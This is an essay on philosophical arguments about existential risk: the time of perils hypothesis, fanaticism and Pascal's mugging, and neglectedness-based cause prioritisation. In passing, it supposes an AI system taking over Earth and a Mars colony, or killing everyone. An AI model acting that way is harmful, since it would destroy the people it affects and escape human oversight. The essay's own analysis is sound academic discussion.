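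Thorstad also tries several changes that might restore the advantage. Future centuries could be more valuable than this one because more people live in them, or live better. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, the effort is worth fv/r. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is then worth 0.5v, or half the value of this century. This rises to 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and to about 60v if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. In each case the same proportional cut is worth far more when the risk is low.

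The value of reducing the risk would be infinite if each century were at least 25% more valuable than the last. That requires growth of only about 0.2% a year, but the growth would have to continue forever. Thorstad notes that if income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

An effort might also have lasting effects. But if the risk were 20% per century, even an effort that removed 90% of it from every century, present and future, would be worth just 45 centuries. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve a reduction like that.

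### What changes if the danger is temporary

The value of prevention rises enormously if the risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v, and an effort that removes a fraction f of the present risk is worth

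f × 0.20 × 10,000v = 2,000fv

That is 2,000 times its value if the risk stays at 20%. A high risk now also makes the effort more valuable, as most people would have expected, because the long future no longer depends on it. These are the results for the imaginary programme, with ten billion lives in each century except in the last row, which uses Bostrom's one billion:

| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
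|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8,200 | $12,000 |
| 20% risk in every century | 50,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% this century, 0.01% in each later one | 100 million | $1 |
| Humanity lasts a billion years if it survives | 10 billion | 1 cent |

Reducing this century's risk is worth a lot only if the perilous period is short. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth 200 centuries if the danger ends after this century, 82 if it lasts five centuries, 3 if it lasts twenty, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend almost anything on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

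The later risk also has to be tiny. If it falls to 1% a century instead of 0.01%, and the danger lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 1.6 centuries instead of 160.

A gradual decline in risk raises the value of the effort much less than a sudden drop does. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on for a billion years. The effort is then worth about 15fv, which is more than fv but far less than 2,000fv.

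### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may yet develop patience, prudence and a sense of common purpose. Thorstad replies that they say little about why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. A world government, for instance, would care about everyone, while a country with 5% of the world's people may care mainly about its own. That gives the world government at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but the risk has to fall by a factor of thousands.

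Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. His model makes the risk depend on total consumption, C, and the output of safety work, H:

risk = k × Cᵉ/Hᵇ

where k, e and b are constants. If the satisfaction from extra consumption declines fast enough, and consumption does not raise the risk much more quickly than safety work lowers it, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption is what makes engineered pathogens or AI dangerous. New technology does that, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And the model describes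 what societies ought to spend. Countries that can leave the cost to others will probably spend less.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. An AI system that had taken over the Earth could easily take over a colony on Mars too, and settlers could carry a pathogen there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

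Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious omission, since AI accounts for much of the risk that worries pessimists. Building the first systems that surpass humans could be a danger that humanity faces only once. If those systems turned out to be safe, they could help detect new pathogens and prevent wars. The risk might therefore fall steeply and soon. Keeping it low would be difficult, because someone could build a dangerous system later, and preventing that for thousands of centuries might require permanent control over what everyone does. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an authoritarian ruler could use such control to make a regime last forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

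### Whether a small probability is enough

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to longtermism, replied to Thorstad in October 2025 with *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He argues that the time of perils hypothesis does not have to be probable. If there is even a 1% chance that it is true, it dominates the average. With a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century, the effort is worth

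0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 2,000fv ≈ 21fv

About 95% of that total comes from the hypothesis with the 1% chance. The imaginary programme would save about a million expected lives, at roughly $95 each. So even if the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive, as Thorstad's paper says, that is not enough reason to set it aside.

Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that a probability of 1% needs evidence too. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which people of the future are tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody should give that a 1% chance just because it would be terrible if true. Countless such stories can be told about the far future, and many are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several strong claims: the risk is very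 high now, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the chance of all this near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000.

Chappell responded in the comments that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, and that he had used 1% to illustrate how averages work. He is right about the mathematics, but the result depends heavily on the probability assigned to the time of perils. Below about 1 in 2,000, that hypothesis adds less to the programme's value than the ordinary case in which the danger never passes. At 1 in 10,000, it lowers the cost per life only from $2,000 to about $1,700.

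So the two philosophers disagree about whether the hypothesis is more or less likely than about 1 in 2,000. The hope for greater wisdom and the plan to settle Mars give little reason to think it is that likely. The argument from AI seems strong enough to justify that probability, because it describes how the danger could end. A figure such as 50% would still be hard to justify, because nobody has shown how any arrangement could stay safe for a million years.

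Thorstad adds that longtermists cannot keep making the same move. Someone might give a 1% chance to the time of perils and also a 1% chance to a disputed moral view on which the argument depends. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 1 in 10,000, and most of the advantage has gone. (Whether such small chances deserve their full weight at all is a further question.)

### Whether creating people is good

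Many people think we should improve people's lives but have no duty to create more happy people. On a "person-affecting" view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them. It is still terrible for those it kills, but the 10¹⁶ later lives add nothing to the value of preventing it, and the programme's cost goes back to $12,000 per life.

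Greaves and MacAskill accept that a person-affecting view could defeat the case for preventing extinction. They reply that AI could also cause a disaster in which a large population exists either way, for instance under a permanent dictatorship. Preventing that would make future lives better without having to add any. A very strict person-affecting view would reject this too, since different people would be born under the dictatorship than in freedom, so no particular person would be worse off. But the same reasoning would make it hard to object to burying waste that will poison people in 500 years, if the decision changes who is born, and few people would accept that.

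This reply works only for some AI disasters. If an AI killed everyone and left behind machines that felt nothing, there would be no future population whose lives could go better or worse. So someone who doubts that creating people is good can count future generations when weighing permanent tyranny, but only present lives when weighing extinction.

Many people think that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. Since any long future will contain some miserable people, some philosophers have concluded that extinction might be an improvement. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Do not go gentle* that this misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. If he is right, the common intuition removes a reason to prolong the human future without giving a reason to end it.

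### Whether anyone can judge the distant effects

Even people who would welcome a good future may doubt that a longer one would be good. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it would be good and a 40% chance that it would be equally bad. Its expected value is then a fifth of that of a certainly good future, a reduction that hardly matters when the stakes are in the trillions. If the chance of a good future is 50%, the expected value is zero. Below 50% it is negative, so extinction would be the better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI could improve a long future whether or not it would otherwise be worth having. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that values and institutions might become fixed this century, which would give people a way to influence the distant future besides making it longer.

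The long-term effects of our actions are also uncertain. Going shopping can delay a stranger by a few seconds and change which children are born, with unpredictable consequences for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill think these effects cancel out in expectation, since we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. Safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to suppose that it is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

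Greaves and MacAskill take more seriously the possibility that we are missing something important. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they know, and can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities. This defends the medieval person's choice as rational, but gives little assurance that money spent to help the distant future will do any good.

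The doubt is harder to answer if people shouldn't assign exact probabilities to such things. Suppose that on some reasonable estimates $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and on others the work raises that chance by the same amount, because the research also helps companies build more powerful systems. With 10¹⁴ future people, the expected result ranges from a billion lives saved to a billion lost. Larger stakes do not help, since they widen the range in both directions. If one option is better than another only when it is better on every reasonable estimate, the safety work is neither better nor worse than spending the money on malaria nets.

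Greaves and MacAskill do not think a reasonable range would include estimates on which AI safety work does less good than malaria nets. They are less sure of this than they are that nobody could reasonably hold such an estimate as their one exact probability. The answer probably varies by project. It is hard to see how better protective equipment against pandemics could make extinction more likely, but much easier to see how research on advanced AI could.

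Malaria nets also affect the distant future. A child who survives may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody knows how those descendants will affect the economy, politics or the risk of war. A donor who thinks such effects are impossible to judge can ignore them, but must ignore them for both the nets and the programme. The comparison then covers only present lives, which the nets save at a lower cost.

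## Whether very small chances should count in full

The argument's third premise is that a small cut in the probability of disaster counts in proportion to its size. Every calculation so far has relied on this. Few people object to the rule at moderate probabilities, but as the chances get smaller, it leads to conclusions that almost nobody likes.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to return tomorrow with ten times its contents. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance of getting the money at only 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal thinks a repayment that large is much less likely.

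The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and would keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

for the price of one, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If he had been a billion times more doubtful, the mugger could have promised a billion times more.

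One answer is that larger promises are less believable. If doubling the promise at least halves the chance that the mugger will keep it, he gains nothing by promising more. Pascal reasons this way about the money, but then mistakenly gives the same probability to every promise, however large.

Another answer adapts an objection to Pascal's original wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise eternal bliss and contradict each other. Similarly, a stranger with magical powers might reward people for refusing muggers, and Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward from the mugger than from such a stranger.

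These are good reasons to keep the wallet, but they depend on the claim that the evidence doesn't support the mugger's offer. They don't settle what to do when a chance is tiny and the evidence for it is sound.

### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any given good for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states this more exactly as the claim that, for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this, since y only needs to be worth more than x/p.

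Ordinary risk-taking is much less demanding than fanaticism. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have Covid-19. Her choice is sensible, even though the cough is probably an allergy and she is probably disappointing her mother for nothing. Fanaticism adds that no chance is too small. Someone can back a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and still reject fanaticism, for example by refusing to act on chances below one in a trillion.

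Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a test case for the full claim. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets and save one life for certain, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that the research would allow an enormous number of happy minds to exist. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the nets, but argues that this intuition is wrong. He notes that people judge small probabilities badly, as when jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of error as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. This is a reason to distrust strong feelings about tiny chances, but it is not evidence that the positronium research is the better choice, so Wilkinson needs a separate argument for that.

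### From a sure good to a long shot in small steps

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin at a deathbed. God gives the dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems an excellent trade. The next ticket gives 100 years and is again 0.1% less likely to work, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the dying person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life that works with a probability of

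0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ < 10⁻²¹

and dies that night.

There are only three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** means accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity** means refusing one of the trades, so that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning.
- **Intransitivity** means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

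A person with intransitive preferences might prefer each new ticket to the last, but the first ticket to the final one. They would pay a small fee for every trade and another to get the first ticket back, and could then repeat the cycle, losing money each time. Beckstead and Thomas therefore concentrate on recklessness and timidity, and find serious problems with both.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

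Wilkinson's best-known argument is that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events affect their choices. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of creating a trillion happy lives, and project B has a 0.05% chance of creating a billion. A is obviously better. Now suppose a billion happy people may also have lived in the remote past, but by coincidence only if A would succeed. The table gives the number of happy lives in each case.

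| | 50% chance | 0.05% chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |
| Remote past | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| A and the past together | 1.001 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| B and the past together | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |

If we count the whole history of the world, A now offers a 50% chance of about a trillion lives and B a 50.05% chance of a billion. Choosing A over B is now one of the devil's trades, because it accepts a slightly lower chance in return for a far larger prize. A timid person refuses some trade of this form, though perhaps not at these exact figures. When they refuse, they no longer rank A above B, even though neither project affects the past. Wilkinson finds it absurd that someone should need to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

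Russell replies that this argument would also count against fanatics. It assumes that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better, and fanatics cannot accept that assumption either, as a gamble called the St Petersburg game shows. The game pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end, so its expected value is infinite.

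H is a free game if a coin lands heads, and T is a free game if the same coin lands tails, so H and T are equally good. If H is added to both as background, H with H pays 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. T with H has the same chances and prizes, except that it pays 2 instead of 0, so it is clearly better. Adding the same background to two equally good options has made one better than the other.

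In Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*| the argument returns in a weaker form, which applies only when the background is independent of the choice.

 

The new version starts from a hypothetical background so uncertain that extremely good and extremely bad totals are both fairly likely. Given that background, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total of value, and more likely to reach some, so it is the better option. Wilkinson argues that it is therefore also better when the background is removed.

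This version avoids Russell's contradiction, but it goes well beyond fanaticism and implies that people should follow expected value in almost every choice, with no allowance for risk. Russell finds neither the original Egyptology argument nor a related one persuasive, and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

### A rescue that improves everyone's chances

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk reaches a similar conclusion about rescues without mentioning distant places. A volcano threatens two islands, and a captain has time to sail to only one. One person is on the small island, which the boat can certainly reach. Four are on the large island, which the boat can reach only if the sea is calm, a 1 in 3 chance.

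Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island. Each of the five has a 1 in 5 chance of being the person on the small island, so sailing there gives each a 3 in 15 chance of rescue. Sailing to the large island gives each a chance of

4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15

which is better for all five. Kowalczyk then argues that learning people's names should make no difference, because everyone's life matters equally. The captain should still head for the large island.

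By the same reasoning, sailing to the large island is better however unlikely the boat is to arrive, as long as the island has enough people on it. This is persuasive because nobody has to give up a certain benefit for an unlikely one, and all five would choose the large island for their own sake. But the argument assumes that it makes no difference whether the captain knows who is on the small island. If the captain does know, one identifiable person loses a certain rescue, and some people will think this matters.

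Fanaticism also has its own problems. A fanatic has to value the St Petersburg game above any prize it can give, and so would give up whatever they won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

### Limits on value and aversion to risk

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose nothing is worth more than saving a trillion lives. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is then worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, which is too little to justify paying the mugger. A one-in-a-million chance can still be worth up to a million lives, so the limit barely weakens the case for the imaginary programme.

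However, the limit has strange effects as the amounts at stake approach it. With a limit of a trillion, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than saving one life for certain. But if both numbers of lives are 100 billion times larger, the certain rescue is better. In *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism, Harris objects that saving a person is no less valuable because someone has already saved others. A limit also brings back the Egyptian problem, because the amount of good already in the world determines how much more can be added before reaching the limit.

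A limit on value also does not always favour the safer option. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a future whose value is close to the limit. Saving one life would add almost nothing to that value, while extinction would destroy nearly all of it. That person may prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

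Risk aversion is another possible way to avoid fanaticism. On one theory, a cautious person gives small chances of winning less than their full weight, for example by squaring them, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. But a prize a million times larger offsets this reduction, so the theory still leads to fanaticism unless it also limits how valuable a prize can be.

Caution may strengthen the case for prevention. Cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which is why they buy insurance, and extinction is among the worst outcomes. Caution counts against prevention only if what people want to avoid is wasting their own money. Tarsney thinks they should care about how things turn out rather than how much difference they personally make.

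### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend the idea. The simplest version fails because people can describe any outcome in more and more detail until each description has a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, in which people ignore only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a fixed total probability. Even this version implies that a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life that falls just above it.

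Small chances can also add up. Suppose a disaster is otherwise certain, and ten million people can each pay $100 for an independent effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of averting it. The chance that at least one effort succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Ten million people could together give humanity a 63% chance of survival by paying a total of $1 billion. But if they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody pays and everyone dies.

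A defender of the threshold could apply it to the whole set of efforts, since 63% is far above any sensible limit. A government that paid for all of them could do this, but an individual donor controls only one, and it seems odd that the same $100 should have value only when it comes from a government.

The example assumes the efforts are independent. If all ten million depended entirely on the same idea being right, they would succeed or fail together, and the total chance would still be 1 in 10 million. Real projects against a single danger often share assumptions, so adding up their chances can greatly overstate the total.

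Tarsney proves that the difficulty affects more than one version of the rule. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures, with 1,000,001 survivors in each. The first offer adds one survivor to every future but subtracts 1,000,001 from the first future. The second offer does the same but subtracts from the second future, and so on. A person who will always risk a one-in-a-million loss for a sure gain accepts every offer. After a million offers, every future has exactly 1,000,000 survivors, one fewer than at the start.

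Anyone who consistently ignores such small differences must therefore prefer every step to the one before, yet prefer the beginning to the end. Tarsney concludes that a general ban on fanatical choices is untenable, but not that fanaticism is true. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism can decline to rank some sure goods against some long shots. They may then choose the sure good many times, as long as they remember their earlier choices and stop before the sequence leaves them worse off. This position is consistent but gives little guidance to a donor who wants to know which option is better.

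### Voting, seat belts and particle colliders

Work on catastrophic risk changes the probability of disaster only slightly, but that probability may itself be substantial. Tarsney compares this work to voting. A candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity has some chance of surviving without a donor's help, and the donation raises that chance slightly.

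The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likewise describes the case for such work as not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 340 million people. The vote is worth an expected $3,400 to the country, and few people would call the voter a fanatic. But voters know that officials will count their votes, and they know which candidate they are helping. A donor to AI safety may not know whether the work will have any effect, or whether it will help or harm.

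Safety rules also depend on very small chances. An American has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, or about 1 in 11 million per trip at three trips a day. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would have no reason to fasten a seat belt on any trip.

Seat belts differ from the imaginary programme because they protect many people from separate accidents, so the number of lives they save across a whole country will be close to the expected number. The programme will save either everyone or nobody. This explains why seat-belt laws feel safer to support, but it is a weak reason to ignore the programme, because a seat belt is worth wearing even though, for a single passenger, it also either saves a life or does nothing.

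Around 2000, some physicists considered whether a particle collider might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted his point that an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the probability was not reassuring. Multiplied by the world's population, that limit allows for about 100,000 expected deaths. The true probability may have been zero, but a safety rule that ignored anything below 1 in 10,000 would have allowed the experiment without further review.

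Kent also warns that nobody can act on all of the countless hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses realistic claims about humanity's long-term future to get a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. Either buying the pint or refusing could conceivably change the course of history. Work on a known danger differs from buying the pint when there is specific evidence that the work is more likely to help than to harm.

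### One donor and a whole field

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, holds that nobody should justify work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. He argues that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, there should be another project with a better chance of an equally large effect. He thinks AI deserves attention because the danger is large and a serious effort against it could succeed.

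Yudkowsky applies this to whole projects and fields, and accepts that each extra dollar will change the probability very little. Suppose that ten million donors give $1,000 each, and that the resulting $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. One percentage point is not a tiny chance, even though each donor's average share of it is only one in a billion. On his view, this would resemble Pascal's wager only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success.

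The distinction is useful, but a large risk does not mean that each effort to reduce it has a large effect. Someone with good evidence that AI is dangerous still needs separate evidence that the research works. A critic replying to Yudkowsky in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* adds that people can go wrong by assigning too high a probability, such as 1 in 2,000, to a far-fetched success. An argument that avoids tiny probabilities can therefore still rest on a bad estimate.

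Even when the field is effective, a donor who gives $1,000 has to count a one-in-a-billion difference in full. On the assumed figures, that difference saves about eight lives in expectation, at roughly $120 per life, without counting future generations. Refusing to count it would cause the same problem as in the example of the ten million efforts, because the field's one-point cut is made up entirely of such differences.

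None of this requires fanaticism. The case for the imaginary programme depends on counting chances of one in a million in proportion to their size, and the case for small donations may depend on doing the same for chances of one in a billion or less. Neither depends on how we treat a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But Bostrom's largest estimate of the number of future lives is 10⁵². If that estimate has even a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth more than saving everyone now alive. Someone who accepts that conclusion is relying on something very close to fanaticism, and the arguments for and against fanaticism remain unsettled.

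## Whether neglected and very hard problems repay extra effort

Giving full weight to small chances of preventing disaster helps the case for prevention only if effort can create those chances. The fourth premise is that it can, and that extra effort lowers the probability of disaster most where few people already work. Nobody can measure how much a past programme lowered the risk of extinction, so advocates argue from guesses about how big a problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how much other people already spend on it.

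### Three ratios

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, first compared problems in this way. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three criteria into ratios. (80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on their careers.)

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

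neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply the three, both percentages cancel and leave

good done / extra dollar

which is what a donor wants to know. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 10,000 lives, and that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of it. If the world spends $100 million on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and saves 1,000 lives. If the world already spends $10 billion, the same $1 million is an increase of 0.01% and saves ten.

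For catastrophic risks, solving 1% of the problem means removing 1% of the risk. 80,000 Hours' scoring table treats ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics as equivalent to cutting the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. Suppose 1,000 people work on these risks and doubling that number would remove 1% of the risk. The extra 1,000 people would then lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a million each, which is as much as the imaginary programme achieves with $100 million. 80,000 Hours calls such results extremely approximate, and this one depends heavily on the guess that doubling the number of people would remove 1% of the risk.

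*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the framework, objects that the algebra is trivial, since anyone can insert a quantity into a fraction and cancel it again, however irrelevant the quantity is. This is correct, so the framework is informative only if we also assume that tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows. If 1% more resources always solves about the same share of the problem, a dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the resources. If tractability varies a lot with size, a field's budget is a poor guide to what the next dollar will do.

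### Problems of unknown difficulty

The usual reason to expect falling returns is that people take the best opportunities first. This makes sense for vaccination, where health workers can start with the villages that are easiest to reach. It is less obvious for a research problem like making superintelligent AI safe, because nobody has a list of the steps and how much effort each would take.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an argument that doesn't need such a list. He imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D on it, and not at all before. They don't know even the order of magnitude of D. For example, they may think there is at most a 30% chance that D lies between any given figure and ten times that figure. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to assume that each doubling of spending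 is equally likely to solve the problem.

If the solution could cost anything from x to y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the chance that the next dollar brings success is the slope of that curve:

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Only z changes as people spend more, so when spending is ten times higher, the next dollar is a tenth as likely to solve the problem.

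If a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, the range spans about 20 doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about five percentage points to the chance of success. The table shows what an extra $100 million achieves under the more cautious assumption that each doubling adds one point. The last column instead assumes that progress grows with the square root of spending, so returns decline more slowly, and is scaled to give the same result in the smallest field.

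| Spent so far | Points added if each doubling adds one | Points added under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| $10 billion | 0.014 | 0.12 |

With equal gains from each doubling, the money does 70 times as much in the smallest field as in the largest. (The first dollar does 100 times as much, but the advantage shrinks as the small field grows.)

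Extra work on a problem can be worthwhile even when the chance of success is low. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a solution would remove all of it. For the imaginary programme to achieve its one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk in a $100 million field, doubling the field's funding would have to raise the chance of success by only 0.001 percentage points. In a $10 billion field, doubling the funding would have to raise it by 0.07 percentage points.

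On this model, difficulty matters less than one might expect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten more doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same 10% chance. Most problems that people can solve are probably easier than that. The essay concludes that tractability usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people bother to analyse. Spending can vary more. 80,000 Hours contrasts about $300 billion a year on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming. A very hard problem may therefore be worth funding if almost nobody has tried to solve it.

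Past failure is not a strong objection either, if a solution exists. In the example with a range from $1 million to $1 trillion, a field that has spent $100 million without success has ruled out the cheapest solutions, so the next doubling of spending has a 7.5% chance of success instead of 5%. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems will turn out to be impossible, and each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one of them. Someone who is 99% sure that no method can control a superintelligence should divide every figure for that problem by 100.

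The z in the formula is everything people have ever spent on the problem, whereas 80,000 Hours scores annual spending. These can differ a lot. If a field keeps losing funders, its annual spending makes it look more neglected every year, although its old results are still available. For persuasion, annual spending is probably the better measure, because officials leave office and their successors need convincing too.

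### How well the rule fits real fields

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from single problems to whole fields. Problems within a field vary widely in difficulty, and if people solve the easier ones first, each doubling of total effort should produce about the same amount of progress. New drugs fit this pattern, since American regulators have approved them at a roughly steady rate while the resources spent on developing them grew exponentially. A shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason, however.

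Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to break down at the beginning and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors followed the logarithmic rule in mature scientific fields but grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in young ones. AI safety is a young field, so the last column of the table may describe it better. In that column, the smallest field's advantage over the largest falls from 70 times to about eight times. That is still substantial, but an ordinary difference in quality between two projects could easily outweigh it.

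Even if returns reliably fall as a field grows, the smaller field isn't necessarily the better choice, as *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out. Malaria nets are well funded and still save a life for about $5,500, while even the first dollar given to many obscure causes would achieve nothing. *Against neglectedness* adds that returns should fall more slowly on bigger problems because there is more useful work to do on them. For example, there is far more to do on global governance than on eliminating one parasitic disease.

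### When little spending is a bad sign

A field may be small because informed people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting a problem. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

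Nuclear risk is a more worrying case. The MacArthur Foundation, long the field's largest private backer, gave the field more than $100 million between 2014 and 2020. In 2021 it said it would leave, after outside evaluators doubted that its programme could achieve its main goal of reducing the material countries can use to make weapons. MacArthur knew the field well, so its exit is evidence that progress is difficult, as well as a reason the field is now short of money.

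This doubt has to be very strong to cancel the advantage of a small field. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a field of $100 million is small because nothing in it works. In the example where each doubling adds one point, an extra $100 million adds 0.1 of a point on average, seven times what it adds in the field of $10 billion. At 99%, the small field gains only 0.01 of a point on average, and the large one is the better choice. Under the square-root rule, a 90% chance is enough to remove the advantage.

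People also neglect catastrophic risks for bad reasons. The benefits of reducing them go mostly to foreigners and future generations, and each country would rather let another pay. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who values a thing ten times as much as the average person should expect to find opportunities ten times as good, by their own standards. These reasons explain why governments and ordinary donors might leave useful work undone, but not why donors who already care about extinction would turn a project down. The next donor should therefore worry much more about a project that several such donors have rejected than about one that governments have ignored.

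### Thresholds and crowds

Some efforts achieve nothing until they are complete. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease and getting AI safety exactly right if any error would be fatal. In such cases, the first and last dollars are equally necessary, and the order in which people do the work does not matter.

Cotton-Barratt's model is itself about a threshold, so this objection barely weakens it when nobody knows where the threshold is. The objection is much stronger when people do know. For example, a network for detecting new pathogens might work only once it has $500 million. Another $50 million would complete the network if other donors had promised $450 million, but would buy only some idle equipment if they had promised nothing. In such a case, a donor should prefer the project that already has more money.

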